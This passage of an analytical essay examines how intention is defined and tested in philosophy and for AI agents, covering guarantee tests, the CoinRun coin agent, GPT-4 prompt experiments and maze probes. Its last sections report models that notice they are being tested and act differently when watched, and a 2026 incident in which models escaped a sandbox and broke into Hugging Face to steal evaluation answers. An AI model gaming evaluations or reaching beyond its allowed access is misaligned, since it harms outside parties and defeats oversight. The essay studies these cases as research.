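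Dispositions can also mislead because of the agent's surroundings. Suppose a terror bomber would not make a second pass because his co-pilot would seize the controls if he tried. On his first pass, he still intends to kill, just as any other terror bomber does. Or suppose a tactical bomber's commander will punish him for flying on any day when the school is closed. He would stay at home if he believed that no children would be there, but he doesn't bomb the factory in order to kill them. Both cases favour treating a disposition as evidence of intention, or at least counting only those dispositions that come from the aim the agent is acting on.

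Bennett doubts that any of this matters morally when the harm is certain. The terror bomber would pursue a survivor and the tactical bomber would not, but if there will be no survivors, neither will face that choice. Before the bombs fall, the tactical bomber also uses all his skill to stay on a course that leads to the deaths, evading the enemy's defences and repairing his bombsight. Bennett is right that the victims are no safer with the tactical bomber. But his argument is about how much the difference between the bombers matters, and it assumes that they intend different things.

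## Formal definitions of intention for artificial agents

The counterfactual tests leave much to judgement, such as what counts as the same plan and what else changes when we imagine an effect away. Computer scientists who want to apply the tests to artificial agents have to settle these questions in advance, because a mathematical definition must specify the answers.

### Choice with commitment

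Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's ideas into a logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent in this logic considers various futures possible and chooses some of them. Its goals are whatever holds in all the futures it has chosen. Cano Córdoba's *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises a *persistent* goal as one the agent stays committed to until it believes that it has achieved it or cannot achieve it. Intentions are a kind of persistent goal.

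The persistence requirement excludes expected side effects from what an agent intends. If the tactical bomber is certain that his raid will kill the children, they die in every future he has chosen, so their deaths are one of his goals in the weak sense. But if he learned that their families had taken them to the hills, he would drop that goal and go ahead with the raid, although he could still kill the children by following them. The goal was therefore not persistent, and he did not intend the deaths. A terror bomber would keep the goal as long as he thought he could achieve it.

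This solution relies on the bomber being able to change his mind about what the raid will do. If he could never give up his belief that bombing the plant will kill the children, the deaths would stay in his chosen futures as long as the raid did, and the logic would provide less basis for distinguishing the two pilots.

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner object that the logic cannot express counterfactuals or how much an agent values an outcome. The logic is also hard to apply in practice to systems that learn from data. Programmers once built agents with explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions, so anyone could find an intention by reading the code, but trained systems contain no such list.

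### Giving the agent the outcome for free

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent by its possible actions, the probabilities it assigns to their effects, and its *utility*, a number for how good each overall result is for the agent. They assume the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

The first definition, a version of the guarantee test, covers intending to *affect* a variable, such as whether someone lives. An agent acted in order to affect the variable if some alternative action would have been at least as good, had the variable been guaranteed to take the value that the agent's chosen action gives it.

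It can take more than one variable to remove the agent's reason for acting, as with the bomber who wants both to destroy a factory and to kill children. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of variables that removes the reason, and conclude that the agent intends to affect all of them.

This doesn't yet specify which outcome the agent wants. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if it happens. So they add that an agent intends to *bring about* a particular value only if it thinks that value is possible and no other possible value would be better for it.

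Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in this addition. An agent can count as intending an outcome it cannot influence, and as not intending the outcome that was its reason for acting. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos to maximise watch time. Suppose users who stay awake watch for an hour, but a few fall asleep with the app running and are recorded as watching for eight. The algorithm chooses videos to affect watch time, and eight hours is the highest watch time possible. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm therefore intends the eight hours, although it can't make anyone fall asleep, and does not intend the one hour, although that is why it chose the videos.

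Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, and suggest "hopes" is a better word. That may be right about the lottery, but it doesn't apply to the hour of watching, which the algorithm does intend.

### The definition from Ward and colleagues

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of giving the agent an outcome for free, but apply it to particular outcomes in particular circumstances.

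The definitions begin with a *structural causal influence model*, a graph that represents the agent's beliefs, with arrows running from causes to effects. Some of its variables are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest depend on chance or on other variables. A *setting* fixes everything random, such as which kind of user has opened the app. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do based on what it observes. Given a setting and a policy, we can calculate every other variable.

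They next specify a *reference set* of policies that the agent could have followed instead. Call the agent's actual policy π and one of these alternatives π′. We then pick some outcomes and some settings, and compare two expected utilities:

Expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when, in those settings, the outcomes are as π would have made them

If this inequality holds, the alternative would be at least as good for the agent as π with those outcomes guaranteed. So the agent preferred π because it would bring them about.

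Finally, the outcomes and settings must be *minimal*, meaning that the inequality fails if we leave any of them out. Without this condition, we could add any side effect to a set that already satisfied the inequality. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. If she were going to get all of this anyway, she would have no reason to donate. She would still have no reason if she were going to get everything except the newsletter, so she does not intend to receive it.

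The settings matter because an outcome sometimes happens by chance. In another example, a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine wanders into the mines anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause that outcome. A minimal set leaves out such settings, and it leaves out the sleeping users for the same reason. Ward and colleagues prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it believes it can't influence.

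### The garage fire

Ward and colleagues use an example to show how the definition treats side effects. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payout at 10 and the garage at 6. He then gains 4 by setting the fire and 0 by doing nothing.

If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still earn Bob 0, and he would still prefer the fire. If he were going to receive the payout anyway, doing nothing would earn him 10, and he would no longer prefer the fire. So he intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

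Bob's certainty about the car doesn't affect these numbers. Regret over losing it would change them but not the result. If the loss reduced his payoff by 1, the fire would give him 3, and doing nothing while the car was destroyed anyway would give him −1.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. There is no such path when Bob doesn't care about the car. There is one when he regrets losing it, but he still doesn't intend the loss. The graph alone can therefore rule out an intention, but establishing one also requires the model's numerical values.

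### A recommender that costs its users sleep

A variant of the recommender shows the definition's limits more clearly. Half the users like comedy and half like drama. The recommender shows all of them addictive videos, and everyone watches and loses sleep. Its only alternative is to show everyone comedy, which only the comedy lovers would watch, and they would lose no sleep. It earns 1 for each user who watches, minus a penalty *c* for each user who loses sleep.

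With *c* = 0.2, addictive videos earn an average of 0.8 per user and comedy earns 0.5. If users were going to lose the same sleep anyway, comedy would earn only 0.3, so lost sleep is not the recommender's reason for choosing addictive videos over comedy. If the drama lovers were going to watch anyway, comedy would earn 1, more than the addictive videos, so the recommender intends the drama lovers to watch. The comedy lovers would have watched under either policy.

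The table adds a recommender that doesn't care about sleep and one that earns a bonus of 0.2 when a user loses sleep.

| Expected utility per user | Penalty of 0.2 | No penalty (*c* = 0) | Bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive videos | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Comedy for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Comedy, if users lose sleep anyway | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Comedy, if drama lovers watch anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
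| Comedy, if both happen anyway | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| **What it intends** | Watching | Watching | Watching and lost sleep |

The definition gives the same result for the recommender with a penalty and the one without. But suppose each could also match its videos to each user's taste, so that everyone watched and nobody lost sleep. This policy scores 1 for both recommenders. The recommender with the penalty would switch to it, because addictive videos score only 0.8. The other has no reason to switch, because without the penalty addictive videos also score 1.

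So the definition distinguishes a means from an unwanted side effect, but not reluctance from indifference. This is correct, because neither a reluctant Ben nor an indifferent one intends to kill the family. A recommender that does not intend to keep people awake may still give no weight to their sleep.

The recommender with the bonus raises a more serious problem. It would show addictive videos even without the bonus, so the lost sleep could be merely a welcome side effect. Yet it counts as intending the lost sleep, however small the bonus. Duff's teacher, who fails an essay on its merits and enjoys the student's distress, would also count as intending the distress if failing the essay took no more effort than passing it. Bob gets a different result because burning his garage is expensive. If he disliked Alice, he would count as intending to destroy her car only if the pleasure of destroying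 it were by itself worth more to him than the garage.

It seems wrong that whether someone intends a welcome effect should depend on how much they give up by acting. The problem arises because a utility measures how good an outcome is for an agent, but not whether the agent acted for the sake of it. Goetz's proposal about decisions had a similar problem, because it also made it hard to distinguish an aim from a welcome side effect.

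### Working from behaviour alone

These calculations require knowing an agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to discover in a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would lead the agent to adopt a different policy.

They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it would choose a policy with the highest expected utility however we changed its environment. It must also prefer its policy to the alternative only when its policy has strictly higher expected utility, so it adopts the alternative if they tie.

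To see why, suppose that guaranteeing an outcome makes the agent switch policies, although it does not intend that outcome by the definition based on utility. The old policy would have produced the outcome anyway, so it earns as much as before. Since the agent does not intend the outcome, the new policy earns less than the old one, even with the guarantee. Switching would then be a mistake that a robustly optimal agent doesn't make. Conversely, if the agent does intend the outcome, the guarantee makes the alternative policy either better than the old one or equally good. An optimal agent has to switch if the alternative is better, and the condition about ties makes it switch if the two are equal.

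Once the drama lovers are sure to watch, the recommender with no penalty earns 1 from either addictive videos or comedy. Without the condition, it might respond to this tie by continuing to show addictive videos, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it never intended anyone to watch.

The behavioural definition also covers a very broad range of systems, as Ward and colleagues accept. By this definition, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it turns off the heating if the room is going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They have applied it to a game-playing agent and to GPT-4, but leave open how far language models meet its conditions.

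### Choosing the alternatives

On these definitions, an agent's intentions depend on which alternatives are in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. He takes the one that will impress his girlfriend over the one that would please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

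This is close to Peet's view that people intend one thing *rather than* another. What the indifferent recommender intends also depends on the alternative. It intends the drama lovers to watch when the alternative is showing everyone comedy. But when the alternative is matching videos to tastes, it has no reason to choose addictive videos, so it intends nothing by choosing them.

Including every alternative can give odd results, even though it may seem the obvious way to avoid an arbitrary choice. Daniel, a philanthropist, values schools and clinics equally. He picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If the five schools were going to get support anyway, he would prefer the other programme for its extra clinic. If the four clinics were going to get support anyway, he would still prefer the programme he chose. With every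 alternative included, he therefore intends to support only the schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both, which seems right.

Moral opinions can also affect which alternatives we compare an action with. Suppose a man saves George when he could instead have saved both Tom and Jim, but doing so would have ruined his new shoes. If we compare his action only with saving nobody, he intends only to save George. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intends to keep his shoes clean as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second result, and suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice. Including that choice helps show what he was unwilling to give up. But two people who agree about everything in his mind could still disagree about what he intended, because they disagree about what he ought to have done.

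### Choosing the variables

The closeness problem arises again in choosing the model's variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the looped-track case, in which the trolley stops only because it hits a man. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because only the collision stops the trolley. If the model has a single variable for his death, the person intends to kill him.

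They think the simpler model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This resembles Harman's suggestion that people can't intend one thing without another if they have never distinguished the two. Both have the drawback that an agent with a more detailed model of the world would intend fewer harms.

The choice of variables can even hide one of an agent's goals. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, both for their own sake and because they will get her a job. In a model with only these two outcomes, guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone make a minimal set. Guaranteeing only the job would not remove her reason to study, because she would still want the grades. She therefore counts as not intending to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. The definition from Ward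 and colleagues has the same minimality condition, so it needs the same fix.

### Ashton's requirements

Formal definitions can also be judged against the twelve requirements in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), which come mainly from English and American criminal law. To intend a result, an agent must be able to know about it, have a choice and act. Its action must cause the result, and it must foresee this. Intent is judged by the agent's own view of the world when it acted. An agent that intends to do something later must be committed to doing it, and one that intends an end also intends the necessary means. Intention doesn't require success, or even that success be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance may intend to kill even though he will probably miss. The remaining requirement is that side effects can be *obliquely* intended.

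Ward and colleagues compare their definition with seven of these requirements and argue that it meets all but the one about side effects. They leave side effects out deliberately because they set out to define direct intention. Ashton gives the example of someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. By Ward and colleagues' definition, this person intends to collect the money but not to kill the passengers, just as Bob does not intend to destroy the car. Ashton considers the deaths obliquely intended. The two positions are compatible as long as we say which kind of intention we mean. Ashton thinks oblique intention is especially important for algorithms because they may be more likely to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal than as the goal itself.

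Ashton's definition of direct intention makes the two kinds of intention hard to distinguish. Under it, a freely acting agent directly intends a result it foresees if it either aims at that result or had another available action that seemed less likely to cause it. By the second condition, Ben directly intends to kill the family, because he could have stopped pumping. Ashton asks whether this condition is too strong, and defends it with the example of a person who knowingly fires a loaded gun at someone's head and denies wanting to hurt him. A court would rightly disbelieve the gunman, but he has no other apparent purpose, whereas Ben does. The condition supports a reasonable inference of intent when nothing else explains the action, though it is too broad as a definition.

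### Grading the evidence from an accident

After an accident, investigators may know how a system behaves without knowing its goals. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to measure how strongly its behaviour suggests an intention. At each moment before the accident, they calculate three probabilities of reaching the harmful outcome:

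- *P*max, if the agent did everything it could to bring the outcome about
- *P*min, if it did everything it could to avoid it
- *P*, if it followed its actual policy

The difference between *P*max and *P*min is the agent's *scope of agency*, or how much it could affect the result. The *intention quotient* measures where its actual behaviour falls between the two extremes:

Intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

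A quotient of 1 means the agent behaved as if it were trying to cause the outcome, and 0 means it behaved as if it were trying to avoid the outcome. The method averages the quotients over the events before the accident, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck on a slippery road. The car's average quotient was 0.73, but its average scope of agency was only 0.18, which means that even a driver trying to avoid the pedestrian could have done little. Cano Córdoba and colleagues had decided in advance to draw no conclusion unless the average scope of agency was at least 0.5.

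They therefore generated similar scenarios, varying the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the car had enough influence for them to draw a conclusion, and its quotient had risen to 0.84, above their threshold of 0.75 for evidence of intentional behaviour.

They also compared three driving policies. Cano Córdoba explains that the first was programmed to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second ignored the pedestrian, and the third was cautious. The policies' final quotients were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.14, respectively. The method thus recovered the differences that the researchers had built into the policies, but in a small simulated world where they could calculate every probability. It would be much harder to apply to a neural network driving on a real street.

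The quotient also doesn't account for what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds up whenever it enters a slow zone. By the quotient, there would be strong evidence that the car intends to speed, although it is trying to obey the limit. He replies that such a car is just as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds on purpose. The danger is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it doesn't show that the car intends to speed.

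A high quotient also does not show that a harm was an aim rather than a side effect. Suppose the tactical bomber can only bomb the plant, which will certainly kill the children, or stay at home, which will spare them. If he bombs the plant, he scores 1, and so does the terror bomber. To separate an aim from a side effect, we would have to compare the tactical bomber only with pilots who also destroy the plant. If every way of destroying the plant kills the children, his scope of agency in that comparison is zero, and his behaviour is no evidence that he intended to kill them. Cano Córdoba and colleagues restrict their comparisons in a similar way by leaving out cars that stop when no pedestrian is near.

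If he could destroy the plant just as well at night, when the school is empty, he would score 0 for flying at night and 1 for flying by day. In such comparisons, the quotient distinguishes reluctance from indifference, as the avoidance test does and the definition from Ward and colleagues does not. The reckless car and the cautious car, for example, had very different scores, although neither was trying to hit anyone.

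## Whether AI systems intend effects, and how it can be tested

The behavioural definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* applies even to a thermostat, so a system can meet it without having intentions in the ordinary sense. We need some idea of what it would take for a language model to intend anything before we ask what it intends.

### Representations and dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) say that a system with beliefs, desires and intentions needs internal states that represent the world and robust dispositions to act. They think language models meet the first condition, but that whether they meet the second is still an open question.

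One of their examples is a model that researchers trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, using lists of moves without any description of the rules or the board. The model developed a representation of the board, which the researchers found by training a *probe*, a separate program used to look for information in a model's internal activity. The probe identified which squares were black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%.

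A system could represent a harm accurately without aiming at anything. The best evidence that language models have aims comes from coding agents, which can work on software for many steps. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, these agents break a task into parts, often write out a plan, run tests, and try something else when the plan fails. This looks like two of the three roles Bratman gives to intentions: finding means to an end and adjusting to stay on course. It is weaker evidence of the third, ruling out options that conflict with the plan.

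They also give reasons for caution. A user's prompt sets the agent's goal, and each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, but neither point seems to count against short-lived intentions. A terror bomber following orders can still intend to kill civilians, and a person with severe amnesia can still intend to make a cup of tea. A more serious worry is that an agent's behaviour has several sources, including its original training, later fine-tuning and the instructions of both developer and user. If these conflict, the agent may not have a single set of goals.

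Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also greatly change a model's behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious problem. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one is trying to win at chess and another to write a poem, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the different behaviour. The first reply allows for intentions within a task, but it means that a test in one conversation may show little about the next. The second could explain almost anything a model does, unless someone specifies beforehand what behaviour would count against it.

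In one paper, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares two kinds of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. According to his PhilPeople profile, *Iwan Williams*, he finds that the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. In a joint paper on whether AI models can be artists, he and his colleagues argue that all three kinds of intention that authorship might require may arise in at least some models.

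We should expect mixed results if intentions play several roles and a system can have some of these without others. One possible difference is in the stability that Bratman describes. If an irrelevant change in wording makes a model abandon its plan, the model lacks that stability, however well it pursued the plan before.

### Does a model have to own its actions?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have "commitment-bearing agency", a more demanding condition than being settled on an outcome. An agent of this kind regards its actions as its own and can answer for them by justifying or repudiating them. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires such agency, which in turn requires states that are meaningful to the agent itself. A thermometer has no such states. Its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that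 way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are like that reading. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure uses those probabilities to select one at random. He argues that this selection is not a choice, even if the model first writes out some reasoning or compares several answers, because the same process produces those too. He adds that a model may generate a statement in one context that people ought to keep their promises and later generate a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

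Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but it doesn't rule out intention either. A general who tosses a coin to decide which of two cities to terror-bomb intends to kill civilians whichever way the coin lands. Users can also remove the randomness by setting a model to always select the most probable token, and this would hardly make the model an agent or stop it from being one.

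Keshet's argument therefore depends on his claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. He supports it by pointing out that training rewards predicting text rather than understanding what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict text, as the Othello model suggests. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for the results of their outputs. Keshet could reply that none of this makes a state meaningful *to the model*. But he doesn't say what facts, physical or otherwise, make a state meaningful to anyone, so it is hard to know what evidence could settle the matter.

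Even if he is right, his conclusion is about responsibility, not intention. A language model might be unfit for blame and still aim at some of its effects and not others, as a cat does when it stalks a bird.

### Aiming without planning

Some artificial agents, such as *model-free* reinforcement learners, cannot predict what their actions will do because they have no model of the world. During training, such an agent tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a numerical reward. After training, it responds to each situation in the way it has learned.

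Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even model-free reinforcement learning agents can have intentions. They use Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The reward gives the agent something like a desire. In place of a belief, the agent has a tendency to act in a certain way, acquired because acting that way produced the result. They admit that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

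Ashton and Franklin also point out that people act intentionally out of habit. An experienced driver brakes at a red light without thinking about what the brake does. The comparison helps, but the driver could explain why she braked if asked, and the learner has no model from which to explain its actions. They conclude that we may be able to call such a system intentional only when we consider it together with the environment it learned in.

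The training environment may not determine what an AI system is aiming at. If two results always occurred together during training, the system would have earned the same rewards by pursuing either.

Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that machines only carry out human intentions. On his account, every machine-learning system starts from an objective that people have specified, its outputs are the product of many layers of human intention, and it forms no intention of its own. He may be right that people's choices lie behind everything a system does, but a system can still learn to pursue something that none of those people chose.

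### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The player normally starts at the left of each level, and the coin is at the far right. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in many different places, went to the coin wherever it was.

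*The Reasons that Agents Act* used these agents in 2024 to demonstrate a behavioural version of the guarantee test. Researchers placed the coin directly in front of each agent, so that the agent was sure to get it. The first agent still went on to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. The second agent no longer travelled to the end, which showed that getting the coin had been its reason.

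On ordinary levels, both agents would have run to the right and collected the coin, so nobody could have told them apart by watching. The first agent collected the coin as a side effect of reaching the end, even though its designers wanted it to get the coin. Researchers found this out only by moving the coin, because they could not infer it from the designers' objective and the training environment together.

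The paper acknowledges that a strict test would also guarantee the coin in combination with other outcomes, but there are far too many combinations to check. The experiment therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. But because the first agent also ignored coins in other places, the coin was probably not even part of its reason.

### Three experiments with GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They added a sentence to a prompt to guarantee some outcome, then checked whether the answer changed. In one prompt, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4's answer was to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, the answer was to chew the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic to it. Because the answer changed once help was certain,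 Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek emergency help.

In another experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user's question already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the question mentioned an apple. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and when that worked, it went back to trying to get them to say "banana". We would expect this behavior if "banana" were its end and "monkey" its means.

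In the last experiment, GPT-4 agreed to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make an explosive, because it refused to translate the instructions once that outcome was guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the purpose of the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, which changed its beliefs. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. If the second explanation is right, they think GPT-4 may have taught the user intentionally. Even then, the user's new knowledge might have been a foreseen side effect of finishing the translation, as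 the deaths were a side effect of finishing Ben's job. That side effect would be unusually closely tied to the task, though, because the purpose of a translation is to let someone understand the text.

The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and drew attention to the explosive. An experimenter could separate these effects by mentioning C-4 without saying that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request as well, its refusal would not be evidence of what it had intended before the sentence was added. The aspirin experiment needs a similar control, such as a message saying that the user's sister is on her way. If that also led GPT-4 to recommend aspirin, the guarantee of emergency help would not be what changed its answer.

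### A maze with a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a goal square in a maze. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. They used five maze sizes and six wall densities, with ten random mazes for each combination, and gave the model ten attempts at each maze.

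The model's moves became less accurate as the mazes got harder. On average, 97.3% were optimal in the smallest mazes and 78.7% in the largest. The model may have pursued the goal just as much in the large mazes but been less able to find the way. According to Arghal and colleagues, Tom Everitt and others proposed a measure in 2025 that takes an agent's abilities into account. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to performance, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

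Some of the mazes contained a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model collected the key in only 17% of runs.

Removing the door works like a guarantee test, because it gives the model the same access that the key would have given it. The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model had mostly been collecting the key as a means. But the model was still somewhat drawn to the key even when it was useless. In the mazes without a door, 75% of the model's inefficient moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, slightly less often than in identical mazes with no key (75.5%).

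Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress this association. So the prompt seems to have given the model an aim, and training a weaker tendency to pursue keys. This fits the worry that a model's behaviour comes from several sources that sometimes conflict.

The mazes contained no harmful side effects, but the version with two routes could easily be turned into an avoidance test by replacing the key on one route with a square where the agent would injure a bystander. A reluctant agent would take the other route, whereas one that wanted to hurt the bystander might take the harmful route even when it was longer.

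### Looking inside the model

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to find out how the model represented the maze. Their better probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It usually found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but was worse at locating walls.

They used these decoded maps to examine the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. If the probe read the model's beliefs correctly, the model was often heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were. Judging intention therefore requires knowing what the agent believes, because the same action can have different aims under different beliefs. Before Ben looks inside the house, for instance, we can't infer his attitude to the family from his pumping.

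The evidence is only suggestive. With four possible moves, and often more than one good one, a mistaken move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity, but its moves changed only when they altered every layer of the network at once. It therefore isn't yet clear which of the representations found with the probes guide the model.

Probes could eventually help to show whether a model foresees a harm. If the model's internal activity reliably represented the harm before it acted, that would be evidence that it expected the harm. To know whether it *intended* the harm, we would still have to find out whether it acted because of that expectation, as the terror bomber does.

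### Why a model's dispositions are hard to read

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why experiments on models are harder to interpret than experiments on animals. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are usually unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour.

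It is also hard to change one thing at a time. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, it kept up that identity and was very difficult to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers think the first prompt actually changed what Gemini believed about itself. An experimenter who edits a prompt to see what a model would do in new circumstances may therefore also change the model's beliefs or goals.

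A prompt can also start a role-play. In one test, the prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who had reason to hide a security breach from the President. The model assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own straight posture and steady voice, as though writing a story. An actor who tells a lie on stage does not intend to deceive the audience. Similarly, a model that harms someone in an invented scenario may only be predicting what such a character would do.

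Another possibility is that the behaviour is a conditioned response. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, a model that refuses any request containing the word "explosive" may be responding to the word rather than trying to prevent harm. Experimenters can check by changing the words while keeping the expected harm the same, and then changing the harm while keeping the words as similar as possible.

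Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and asked for the most likely job of each prompt's writer. It often guessed that the writer was an AI safety researcher or an engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. Larger and newer models generally found the benchmark's prompts less believable. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so the results don't show that they were suspicious during the original task.

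A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. It might avoid a harm because it expects researchers to be watching, and then cause the same harm when it thinks nobody is. Or it might cause a harm in a test because it believes the victims are imaginary. In that case it doesn't foresee any real harm, and its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do to real people.

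A model's written reasoning can help show what it intends, since it sometimes contains an explicit plan or a doubt about whether the situation is real. But Smith and colleagues warn that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. They suggest that agents that take real actions may be easier to interpret than chatbots, because an agent's actions can conflict with what it has said. A useful test would also present the same choice in many wordings and settings. If the model avoids a harm in nearly all of them, it is much less likely to be giving a conditioned response to one phrase.

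### An agent that broke in to find the answers

A security incident in July 2026 shows how these distinctions apply to a real harm. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to solve cybersecurity problems. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), a model broke out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, to cheat by stealing the answers. Hilbert reports that the campaign lasted four and a half days and included roughly 17,600 actions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that more than one model was involved, so speaking of a single agent may be a simplification.

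If the agent did have aims, it was presumably trying to do well in the evaluation, but the accounts describe this slightly differently. Hilbert writes that it was trying to score higher. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, reporting OpenAI's own account, describes the models as searching for a solution to the evaluation problem. A stolen answer will satisfy a student who wants only a good mark, but not one who wants to work out the problem. If the agent was after the answers, it seems to have been more like the student who wants only a good mark.

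In that case, the agent entered the company's systems as a means of getting the answers. A guarantee test could check this by putting the same answers somewhere the agent had permission to use. If the agent no longer tried to enter the company's systems, it had been entering them for the answers.

The break-in was itself a harm to the company, which raises the closeness problem again, because the agent needed to get in but didn't need the entry to be *unauthorised*. It might have been just as willing to use a password that someone had given it. But if it knew that it was entering another company's systems without permission, it intended to do something that wronged the company, whether or not the lack of permission was useful to it. Similarly, a burglar who would be happy to take a painting that the owner had abandoned still intends to take a painting that he knows belongs to someone else.

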